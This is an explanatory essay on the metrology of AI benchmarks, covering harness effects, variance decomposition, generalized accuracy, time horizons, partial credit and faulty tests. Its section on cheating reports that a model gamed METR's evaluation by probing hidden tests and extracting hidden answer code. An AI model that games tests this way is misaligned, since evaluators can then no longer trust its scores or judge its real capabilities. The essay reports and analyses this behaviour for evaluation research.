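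The severity of the problem also depends on the kind of system. Mari (2026), in *Framing Issues of Measurement in AI*, sorts AI systems into three classes. Class A contains traditional systems that classify things or predict numbers, such as spam filters. Mari considers their measurand well defined, because evaluators can compare the output with correct labels, and he considers the remaining measurement problems solved or well known. Class B contains generative systems that answer a single request without context, for example by translating a text. Their measurand is "not so well defined", because people may not share criteria for judging the result. Class C contains chatbots, whose replies depend on the conversation so far. Mari describes their measurand the same way, but rates the problems "unsolved, very hard", compared with "partially solved, hard" for class B. He knows of no benchmark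 specifically for tasks that depend on context.

The scheme is a useful rough guide, but the task matters at least as much as the class. Evaluators can check a chatbot's answer to a question about rainfall against a stored correct answer, as they can with a spam filter's output. Mari's examples of class A include sentiment analysis, where evaluators could easily disagree about whether a sarcastic review is positive.

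### The objection that capabilities are not quantities

Even with clear definitions and fixed conditions, a capability might not have a value that a test can find. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, says that physical measurement relies on well-established axioms. For example, the lengths of two rods laid end to end add up. The attributes people ascribe to AI, such as capability and robustness, overlap or lack clear definitions, and he thinks the theoretical basis even for putting them in order can be weak.

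Perrier draws on the representational theory of measurement, in which numbers represent a relation among things, such as "is at least as capable as". A scale can exist only if the relation obeys certain rules, such as transitivity. If A is at least as capable as B, and B is at least as capable as C, then A must be at least as capable as C.

This rule is easy to break. Suppose the ranking from best to worst is A, B, C in algebra; B, C, A in geometry; and C, A, B in statistics. If "more capable at mathematics" means "better in most subjects", then A is more capable than B, B than C, and C than A. No numbers assigned to A, B and C can represent these comparisons. An evaluator can get an order by averaging the three subject scores, but that order depends on the weights she chooses for the subjects.

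Voudouris and colleagues, by contrast, accept the standard philosophical position that dispositions come in degrees and can be compared, so that one glass can be more fragile than another. This works well when one system has a higher success rate than another at every level of difficulty, but less well when the systems' success rates cross as difficulty increases. If one system multiplies two-digit numbers better and another multiplies five-digit numbers better, neither is simply the better multiplier. An evaluator can still compare them at a given number of digits, or by the longest numbers that each multiplies correctly 90% of the time.

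Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, offer an answer for broader abilities, which is to replace a single number with 18 scales. The scales cover areas such as logical reasoning and knowledge of various fields, and written rubrics define how much each task demands on every scale, from 0 to 5 and above. Zhou and colleagues had a language model apply the rubrics to 16,108 tasks, then used the results of 15 language models to estimate each model's 18 abilities. These estimates don't depend on which other systems they tested. In a simplified example with four scales, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low. Zhou and colleagues used the demand levels to predict success on individual tasks, and their predictions were better than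 those of the methods they compared, especially on new kinds of task.

This is good evidence that the levels carry information about the systems, and it is evidence against the objection that abilities can't be put in order, at least within each scale. It doesn't by itself show that the step from level 2 to level 3 is as large as the step from 3 to 4, which matters for averaging the levels or attaching a standard uncertainty to them.

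An evaluator can also avoid much of the dispute by measuring something narrower. The probability that a given system succeeds on a task from a given pool under given conditions is a quantity, whether or not "mathematical ability" is one. The second evaluator's 78% estimates such a probability, which exists only relative to her procedure. She could estimate it to within a percentage point and still not know how well the same model would handle a company's accounts.

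## Does a score describe the model or the model with its harness?

In September 2026, ARC Prize published two scores for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. The model scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The benchmark consists of turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal, and scores higher by finishing in fewer moves.

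The harnesses differ in what the model can see on each turn. With the Standard harness, the model writes visible notes, and the harness carries forward whatever the model chose to keep. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from earlier requests available and condenses the conversation when it gets long. OpenAI designed both Provider Adapter features for its own models.

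The 62.7% and 99.9% scores come from different settings for reasoning effort, which controls how much Astra reasons before it acts. At the highest setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. With reasoning effort set to none, it scored 35.2% and 96.7%. Across all six settings, its score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% with the Standard harness, but only from 96.7% to 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Someone who had tried only the Provider Adapter would conclude that reasoning effort hardly affects how well Astra plays.

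ARC Prize treats the Standard figure as the "apples-to-apples comparison across providers", because every model plays through the same minimal interface. The Provider Adapter figure measures how well a model does with the features its own provider built for it. ARC Prize now publishes both and labels each result on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* with the harness used.

News coverage often omitted the harness. According to *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, from the technology news site TNW, the comparison that spread set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. TNW admitted to having made the same comparison. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra got 62.7%, so Astra's lead on that harness is still large, but it is 55 points rather than 92. Sol also does better when it can keep its reasoning. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings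 tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports Sol's gain from the two settings that distinguish the Provider Adapter.

### Why nobody can test a bare model

It would be convenient to remove the harness and test the model alone. A formal definition in *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of harnesses on medical tasks, makes it clear why this is impossible. A harness h is three procedures, C, U and T, which run a model m on a task x by repeating these steps:

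cₜ = C(sₜ),  aₜ ~ π(· | cₜ),  (oₜ, sₜ₊₁) ~ U(· | sₜ, aₜ; x)

Here sₜ is everything on record at step t, including the history, the files and the remaining budget. C turns this into the context cₜ, the text the model receives. The model responds with aₜ. U carries out the response, collects the result oₜ and updates the record. T determines after each round whether the run stops. The model appears only in the middle step, as π, which gives the probability of each possible response to a given context.

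An evaluator who pastes the rainfall question and file into a chat window and reads one reply has used a harness, though she may not think so. She has chosen a C that gives the model the question followed by the file, a U that does nothing, and a T that stops after one reply. The bare model is π for every possible context. It is well defined, but it has no score until someone decides which contexts it will get.

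At the opposite extreme, a harness can do so much of the work that the score describes only the harness. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) audited their own benchmark, ComtradeBench, in which a system downloads trade records page by page and submits a clean copy. The original harness retried failed requests, removed duplicates, dropped summary rows and submitted the result. Two leading models each averaged 97.5, and a script with no language model scored 96.8. When the researchers ran seven models on one of the tasks, all seven submitted identical files in every run.

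They then gave those jobs to the models and compared the submissions with the true records. Four models got a perfect score, one got 0.4 and two got 0. This looks like a better test of the models, but it still doesn't test bare models, because the new harness also made them write out the whole cleaned data set. In a larger run, one of the weakest models had fetched most of the rows in an intermediate version of the test, but submitted an empty file when it had to do everything. Its zero partly reflects the copying that the harness required.

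### Four ways to define the quantity

A score therefore always belongs to a model and a harness together, and a description that names only the model leaves the measurand loosely defined. Suppose two models take the same benchmark with two harnesses:

| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 50 | 55 | 60 |
| Model B | 55 | 58 | 56.5 | 58 |

Both 60 and 50 fit the description "A's score on this benchmark", just as the thicknesses at two spots on a sheet of plastic both fit "the thickness of the sheet". An evaluator can make the description more specific in at least four ways, each of which defines a different measurand.

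An evaluator can name one harness and use it for every model, just as one can measure every sheet of material at the same marked spot. Model A then wins by 5 points with harness 1 and loses by 8 with harness 2. A formula can convert a rod's length at one temperature to its length at another, but no formula converts scores between harnesses, so the choice of harness decides which model wins.

She can average over a stated set of harnesses, which corresponds to the sheet's average thickness. B then wins by 1.5 points. The set is part of the measurand's definition. If a third harness gave A 70 and B 55, A would win on average, 60 to 56.

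An evaluator can report each model's best score over a stated set of harnesses, like measuring an object's thickness at its thickest point. By this measure, model A wins by 2 points. The best score describes how far a model can get with a suitable harness, but the highest of several noisy scores also tends to be a lucky one.

Or she can score each model with the harness that people will actually use. If A's developer sells it with harness 2 and B's developer sells it with harness 1, the relevant scores are 50 and 55, so B ranks higher. A's 60 is not relevant because customers of A's developer don't get that combination.

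ARC Prize's Standard figure is the first kind. Its Provider Adapter figure is closer to the fourth, although a company's finished product may add its own tools and instructions.

The reason these measurands can disagree is that the gap between the models changes with the harness. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, express this by splitting the variance of the scores S into three parts:

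Var(S) = Var_M(E_H[S]) + Var_H(E_M[S]) + Var(model × harness)

The first term is the variance of the models' averages over the harnesses. The second is the variance of the harnesses' averages over the models. The third, the *interaction*, is the remaining variance. In the invented table, the overall mean is 55.75. The models' averages lie 0.75 on either side of it, which gives a variance of 0.56. The harnesses' averages are 57.5 and 54, which gives a variance of 3.06. If the effects of model and harness simply added, A would score 56.75 with harness 1. It scores 3.25 more, and the other three cells are also off by 3.25, so the interaction is 3.25², or 10.56, which is 74% of the total. If the interaction were zero, A's lead or deficit would be the same with every harness, and the first three measurands would rank the models identically.

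### Does the harness matter more than the model?

Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that on long tasks, when the models are about equally good, the harness often affects scores at least as much as the choice of model. They tested this on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of fixing reported problems in real Python software. They ran three models with three harnesses, twice each. The minimal harness passes the whole history to the model and never retries a failed tool call. The improved one condenses the history, simplifies the tool descriptions and retries failed calls. The full one adds self-checks, detection of repeated actions and a way to return to an earlier state. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

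| | Minimal | Improved | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

They calculated that the variance across harnesses averaged 18.48 over the three models. The variance across models averaged 2.37 over the harnesses, so they report that harnesses varied 7.8 times as much as models. But both averages include the interaction between model and harness. Separating the three parts as in their formula gives 16.67 for the harness, 0.56 for the model and 1.81 for the interaction, or about 87.5%, 3% and 9.5% of the total.

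The harness clearly mattered in this experiment, since going from the minimal to the full harness raised every model's score by at least 8.5 points. But the ratio is weak evidence about harnesses and models in general. Zhang, Xu and colleagues chose these three models because a public leaderboard gave them almost equal coding scores (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6), which kept the model part small. They also built harnesses ranging from bare to fully equipped, which made the harness part large. If Kimi K2.6 had scored 20 points lower with every harness, the model part would have been about 102, six times the harness part, and the other two parts would not have changed. The researchers say that 7.8 is not universal and that their claim covers only comparable models. They also acknowledge that they can identify comparable models only by relying on leaderboards that different harnesses have already affected.

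In their experiment, a different model also scored highest with each harness. The models' order reversed in six of the nine possible comparisons of two models across two harnesses. Two of those six reversals depend on Kimi K2.6's half-point lead over GPT-5.4 with the improved harness, a difference of one success in 200 attempts.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, reports large effects on the same benchmark. In Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*, changing only the scaffold makes a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, and Epoch considers the scaffold the biggest single influence on overall performance. It also warns that adapting the harness to each model risks tuning the system to the test. Epoch has changed its own harness too. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, it upgraded the scaffold significantly in February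 2026, so scores from before and after that date are not necessarily values of the same quantity. (Epoch now marks the benchmark as flawed.)

In other comparisons, the effect of the harness relative to that of the model varies widely. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models with three harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. Model and harness also both varied in Claw-SWE-Bench, whose results *Doc2Harness* (2026) summarises, and in Agents' Last Exam, which Liu and Han (2026) discuss in *What Does a Harness Buy?* The table shows the difference in percentage points between the highest and lowest scores.

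| | Harness varies, model fixed | Model varies, harness fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | 8.5 to 13 | 2.5 to 5 |
| Vats and Golev | 2 to 8 | 4 to 10 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 4.9 | 16.8 |
| Claw-SWE-Bench | 27.4 | 29.4 |

The harness outweighs the model only in the row where the researchers had matched the models in advance. Agents' Last Exam compared twelve models but only five harnesses, and a larger group usually has a wider range. Liu and Han point out that one harness in Claw-SWE-Bench scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one, so part of the benchmark's 27.4-point range comes from how well each harness was connected.

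The claim that harness choice often outweighs model choice holds for some sets of models and harnesses but not others, because the variance due to harnesses depends on which harnesses the evaluator includes.

### Comparing finished products

Much of the largest harness effect comes from bare or badly connected harnesses. Differences tend to be smaller between products that developers have already worked on. Vats and Golev tested three widely used open-source harnesses, Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands, on 50 tasks. The harnesses solved 48%, 50% and 50% of the tasks with Qwen 3.6 Plus, and 38%, 46% and 46% with MiniMax M2.5. The 95% interval for the 8-point gap runs from 0 to 18 points. Users would probably see larger gaps, because Vats and Golev gave all three harnesses largely the same instructions and the same guide to working methods.

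Token use differed much more. Goose used about 28,000 tokens per solved task with Qwen, and OpenCode used about 1.15 million, roughly 40 times as many. The ratio was about the same with MiniMax. Differences in how the harnesses count tokens may explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it. The harnesses also failed in different ways. Goose tended to stop when it got stuck, OpenHands sometimes submitted wrong solutions, and OpenCode more often ran out of time. A pass rate counts giving up and submitting faulty code equally as failures, although the difference matters to anyone who has to check the work.

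Vats and Golev ran each combination once, so they could not tell a harness effect from the variation between two identical runs. Liu and Han set out to fix this. They ran seven models with Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and then reran many of the combinations with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a rerun changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks at the median. Swapping the harness also changed 13%, and swapping the model changed 26%. (By this standard, the repeat runs of Zhang, Xu and colleagues agreed unusually well. If 7 tasks in 100 change their outcome at random, two runs will typically differ by about √7, or 2.6 points, but none of their nine pairs differed by more than 1.)

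No harness was consistently best across the seven models. For the four models that Liu and Han also ran on the 445 easier tasks, the average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent was 0.2 points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2. Some individual models showed larger differences between harnesses. On those easier tasks, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower with OpenCode than with the other two harnesses. One likely cause is that a limit on response length cut the model off, and OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, did not prompt it to continue. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher with OpenCode than with mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks, but its scores with the two harnesses were within 2 points of each other on the easier ones.

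In terms of the variance formula, Liu and Han found almost no harness effect on average but some large interactions. OpenCode would look like a bad harness if tested only with Qwen, and like a good one if tested with DeepSeek on the hard tasks.

The harness may affect scores more on newer and longer tasks. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), Claude Opus 5 scored between 0.30 and 0.57 on Terminal-Bench 4 with five harnesses and a limit of eight hours per task. This 27-point range is probably too large to be rerun variation alone, though a rerun would settle it. OpenHands scored highest, and Claude Code, made by the model's developer, came second with 0.49. On TUA-Bench, another benchmark in the study, Claude Code came first with 0.69 and OpenHands scored 0.65.

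Conditions outside the harness, such as the context limit, can also determine whether its design matters. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, compared two configurations of one harness. The first passed the whole conversation to the model, while the second shortened old tool results as the context filled and intervened when work stalled. With only 20,480 tokens of context, the first configuration produced 43 complete solutions out of 169 and the second produced 72. A report may therefore need to give a harness's configuration as well as its name. It may also need to give the version, because popular harnesses release updates more than twice a day, according to a study that Liu and Han cite.

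A developer's own product isn't necessarily the best harness for its model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates *time horizons*, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), neither of these commercial coding agents seemed to outperform METR's default harnesses for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. One of those defaults is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. This supports METR's use of its own harnesses for those two models, but the interactions in Liu and Han's data are a reason to repeat the check for later models.

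### When the harness changes the ranking

Most people who read a leaderboard want to know which model is better, so it matters most how often a change of harness reverses the order. Small studies can only suggest an answer. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues ran three models with the four harnesses that come with τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations. GPT-4o tied with Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one harness and came last under another. Changing the harness moved a model's average reward by up to 0.267, which is four of the 15 tasks run for each combination of model and harness, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

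Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, used far more data: 29,923 attempts by 54 models on nine benchmarks, taken from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs models with several harnesses. They applied *generalizability theory*, a method from educational testing that splits the variation in scores by its sources. Their *inter-scaffold reliability* describes how well two harnesses, drawn at random and run on the same n tasks, agree about the differences between models:

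ρ = (σ²_M + σ²_IM/n) / (σ²_M + σ²_IM/n + σ²_MA + σ²_e/n)

In this formula, σ²_M is the variance of the lasting differences between models, σ²_IM comes from models being better at particular tasks, σ²_MA is the interaction between model and harness, and σ²_e is the remaining variation. A value of 1 means that the harnesses agree perfectly. The estimates ran from 0.15 (95% interval 0.004 to 0.58) on Online-Mind2Web, which tests website use, to 0.85 (0.63 to 0.95) on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether a system can reproduce scientific results. The intervals are wide because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses, but they don't overlap. The harness has little influence on which model looks best on some benchmarks and a great deal on others.

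Using the same data, Hardy and colleagues estimated reliabilities between 0.94 and 0.99 for ranking fixed combinations of model and harness, compared with 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the models themselves. The reliabilities differ because the interaction between model and harness counts as error when the measurand is the model, but as useful information about which pairs work well together when someone is choosing a combination to deploy.

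In the pooled data, Hardy and colleagues found about a 50% probability that harnesses differ more than models overall, which again doesn't support a general rule that the harness matters more. But they found an 84% probability that the harness has more influence than the model on which tasks a system solves.

Running more tasks cannot remove the interaction. As n grows, the terms that involve tasks shrink to zero, and the reliability of a model ranking approaches a ceiling:

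σ²_M / (σ²_M + σ²_MA/k)

where k is the number of harnesses. If the interaction is as large as the differences between models, two harnesses give a ceiling of 2/3 and eight give 8/9, however many tasks there are. Hardy and colleagues estimate that an unlimited supply of similar tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings by at most 0.10 on any of the nine benchmarks. On Online-Mind2Web it would go from 0.148 to 0.153. An evaluator who wants to rank models there would do better to spend the money on more harnesses, for the same reason that an engineer with an unmarked sheet gains more from measuring at several spots than from buying a better micrometer.

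## Which tasks count, and what counts as success?

Hardy and colleagues, who estimated how well harnesses agree, treated each benchmark's tasks as a sample from an unlimited supply of similar ones. An evaluator who cares only about the benchmark's own tasks could run the same test and get the same percentage, but she would be measuring a different quantity. Its uncertainty would be smaller because she would not have to account for the sampling of tasks. The description of a measurand therefore has to specify which tasks the score covers. It also has to specify what a system must do on a task to earn credit.

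### The benchmark's own questions or others like them

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US metrology institute NIST, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy* from *generalized accuracy*. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on a benchmark's fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential questions similar to those.

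The uncertainties differ because a repeat of the evaluation would mean something different in each case. For benchmark accuracy, the questions stay the same, and only the model's random choice of tokens can change the score. For generalized accuracy, a repeat would also draw new questions. Let n be the number of questions, k the number of runs per question, and pⱼ the probability that the model gets question j right. Let w be the average of pⱼ(1 − pⱼ), which measures how inconsistent the model is on a single question, and v the variance of pⱼ from question to question. Then:

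u²(benchmark) = w / (nk)

u²(generalized) = v / n + w / (nk)

Suppose that out of 200 tasks, a model always solves 100, solves 60 half the time and never solves the other 40. Its expected score is 65%, w is 0.075 and v is 0.1525. The table gives the standard uncertainty in percentage points.

| | One run per task | Ten runs per task |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | 1.9 | 0.6 |
| Generalized accuracy | 3.4 | 2.8 |

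The 3.4 points for one run match what the usual formula gave for the first evaluator's 65%. NIST's *New Report*, which summarizes work by Keller and colleagues, describes the same pattern in real data, where the usual formula gives intervals that are valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy. Extra runs can make the uncertainty of benchmark accuracy as small as the evaluator likes, but they can't bring the uncertainty of generalized accuracy below 2.8 points. Only more questions can reduce it further. As a result, some pairs of models differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

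Keller and colleagues recommend considering a *generalized linear mixed model* (GLMM) for the second quantity. In its simplest form, for model i and question j, it is:

ln(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = θᵢ − bⱼ,  bⱼ ~ N(0, σ²)

This is the Rasch model again, with ability θ and difficulty b, plus the assumption that difficulties are normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Ability is a *fixed effect*, a separate number that the evaluator estimates for each model. Difficulty is a *random effect*, meaning the evaluator treats the questions as draws from a population and estimates how much difficulty varies across it. Generalized accuracy is the average of p over that population. If σ is 2, a model with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of correctly answering a question of average difficulty, but a generalized accuracy of only about 65%.

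The choice of random effects determines which population a result applies to. The appendix to *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) compares language models that answered yes-or-no questions about 200 research papers. Its generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) has a random effect for the paper and a fixed effect for the question, so the comparison applies to similar papers but not to other questions.

When NIST tested models on GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, the GLMM gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy to simple averaging, with narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on the assumptions that the questions are a fair sample and that their difficulties are roughly normally distributed. The simple form above also assumes that a model with higher ability does better on every question. The 40 tasks that the imaginary model never solves would fit the normality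 assumption poorly if other models never solved them either. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions from the data, and Keller and colleagues claim better precision only when the statistical model is well specified.

The statistical model also separates variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of AI models averaged roughly 83% on two sets of tasks from another benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard, one about small tables of data and the other about whether arguments are valid. The AI models were more consistent on each table question than on each argument question, but their results varied more between table questions. An evaluator interested in generalized accuracy would therefore gain relatively more from adding questions to the table set and runs to the argument set.

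However, no formula can define the population. The writers of the 200 tasks about tables did not draw them from a larger pool, and people could disagree about whether a table of hospital admissions is "similar" to one of rainfall. Generalized accuracy is closer than benchmark accuracy to what most readers want to know, but its definition is looser, and the σ in the formula doesn't include the uncertainty this adds.

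### How long a task, and how reliably?

METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, puts a score in units of a skilled person's working time. METR estimates it from successes and failures on software tasks of many lengths. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describes the underlying assumption, which is that a task's difficulty for an AI depends linearly on the logarithm of the human time. This gives a curve of the form:

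p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h₅₀)^β)

Here t is the human time, h₅₀ is the 50% horizon, and β describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, h₅₀ / 4^(1/β). If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and if β is 0.5, it is a sixteenth.

The two horizons can rank models differently. Suppose model A has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a β of 1, while model B has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.5. At 80% success, A's horizon is 2 hours and B's is 45 minutes. Someone who can easily spot a failed attempt and try again might choose B, while someone who needs the work done right the first time would choose A. Model B's time horizon has no single value until someone specifies the success rate.

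Horizon estimates also depend on the curve assumed to relate human time to task difficulty. Fithian recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks with a curve that could bend, and found it nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### When a model cheats

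In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol and published three 50% horizons for it. Sol had cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its default type of harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in an intermediate submission to reveal information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

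| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Discard the attempt | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Count as success | over 270 | not given |

Suppose Sol attempts a task ten times, solves it by permitted means four times, cheats four times and fails twice without cheating. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure and 80% if it counts as success. If the evaluator discards the four runs with cheating, the rate is four out of six, or 67%.

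Each rule defines a different quantity. Counting cheating as failure, METR's standard method, estimates how often Sol solves tasks legitimately when cheating is possible. Counting it as success combines legitimate solutions with cheating. Discarding the cheating attempts leaves only the runs in which Sol did not cheat. If Sol cheats mostly on the tasks it finds hardest, those runs will overstate its success rate.

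METR considers none of the three numbers a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several informative long tasks, which explains the very wide interval. The figure of over 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Even the 11.3-hour figure depends on how well METR detected the cheating, and undetected cheating would make it too high. It could also understate Sol's ability, because without a shortcut Sol might have properly solved some of the tasks it cheated on. METR adds that the harness's prompts and the wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

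METR did judge that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models. It based this on scores that OpenAI supplied from other benchmarks and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

The rule can also affect rankings. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, 11.3 hours put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. A fair comparison would have to apply the same rule to all three models, and Sol's rank could depend on the rule chosen.

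METR has since changed the tasks as well. Its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one open-ended task, models had to design new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Two systems with 11-hour horizons, one measured on the old tasks and the other on the new ones, may not be equally capable.

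In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a program can grade, and that real work is messier. He reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon on its own internal tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. This doesn't make METR's figures wrong, since they cover different tasks, but it is a good reason not to use them to forecast office work.

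### Finished tasks and partial credit

In June 2026, the best score on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long tasks on a desktop computer, was 20.6%. In September, OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra. Most of that difference comes from the scoring rule.

XLANG Lab and collaborators (2026), in *OSWorld 2.0*, describe 108 tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the AI system has to file an expense claim. It reads the rules, finds receipts in an email account and a bank's website, reacts to an email that arrives halfway through, and asks the user about an inconsistency before submitting. The scorer then compares the final state of the computer with a list of checkpoints, 27 per task on average. If sᵢ is the share of the credit earned on task i, from 0 to 1, the formulas in *RSIAgent* (2026), a study that used the benchmark, are:

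Partial = 100 × Σ sᵢ / N

Binary = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

The 20.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 is a binary score, while Astra's 72.6% is a partial score. With the same settings, Opus 4.8 had a partial score of 54.8%, so the gap in partial scores is about 18 points rather than 52. Those two partial scores also come from different sets of tasks. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company used the August release of the benchmark and only the 82 tasks that work without internet access. OpenAI also notes that its figures for Claude models do not use the modified tasks and grading from the Claude Fable 5.1 system card.

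Partial and binary scores can differ widely because one missed checkpoint fails the whole task. If a system passed each of 27 checkpoints independently with a probability of 95%, its partial score would be 95%, but it would finish only 25% of its tasks. Raising the 95% to 97% would raise the binary score to 44%. Real checkpoints are not independent. If they were, Opus 4.8 would finish almost no tasks at 54.8% per checkpoint, but it finished a fifth of them, so the checkpoints it passed must be concentrated in certain tasks.

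The rule can also reverse a ranking. With several actions allowed per step, GPT-5.5 scored higher than Claude Opus 4.7 on partial credit (49.5% against 48.9%), but Opus 4.7 finished more tasks (18.2% against 13.0%). The two scores also differ widely for newer models. The *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) cites Anthropic's results on a later revision of the benchmark, where Claude Opus 5.5 led Claude Fable 5.1 by 1.1 points on partial credit (81.8% against 80.7%) and by 5.9 points on finished tasks (48.7% against 42.8%). On *CLASHarness* (2026), another computer-use benchmark, Astra had a mean score of 66.8% but a pass rate of 28.7%.

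Whether partial credit or binary scoring is better depends on how useful an unfinished task is. A half-edited video may save someone an afternoon, while an expense claim with the wrong amount may be worse than no claim. Partial-credit scores also depend on how many points the benchmark's designers gave each checkpoint, and binary scores depend on which details they decided to check.

### Errors in the tests

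XLANG Lab gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the scorer checks only the waypoints, a driving route could get full credit. The team looked for loopholes like this, and for rules that reject acceptable answers, before releasing the benchmark. OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, the 500 Python repair tasks on which researchers compared harnesses, after it had been in wide use for well over a year.

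In SWE-bench, a model receives a description of a problem and the code, and it solves the task only if its change passes every hidden test. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. They found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the description left open. For example, one task from the pylint project is to add support for type hints, but its tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so correct repairs under any other name fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description didn't mention. The description of one task from the sympy project covers one bug in a function, while its tests cover three.

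Whether the pylint failure is an error depends on the measurand. If the measurand is "the share of these 500 tasks on which the model's change passes the stored tests", the tests are part of the definition, so a repair that fails them for using the wrong name counts as a failure. Metrologists call a quantity that is defined only relative to a stated procedure a *method-defined measurand*. If the measurand is instead "the share of the described problems that the model repairs", counting that repair as a failure is a systematic error, like the faulty thermometer's. Most people who quote a SWE-bench score mean something like the second definition, and OpenAI judged the benchmark by it.

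Under a third description, "how well the model repairs unfamiliar software", a model's memory of the software is another source of error. One task's tests require a parameter called `edit_only` that its description doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. Its repair works, so the pass is correct under the other two descriptions, but it is weak evidence about code the model has never seen. All the leading models OpenAI probed could reproduce some original repairs or details of task descriptions. Such memory can change rankings because models may have seen different amounts of the material, whereas a test that no model can pass lowers every score by the same amount.

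OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter picked out 286 suspect tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final judgement, classed 200 of these as broken, while human engineers classed 249 as broken. The difference shows that "broken" is loosely defined. A good engineer can often infer an unstated requirement from the surrounding code, so a test for it might be fair. OpenAI gave its agents access to the code for this reason.

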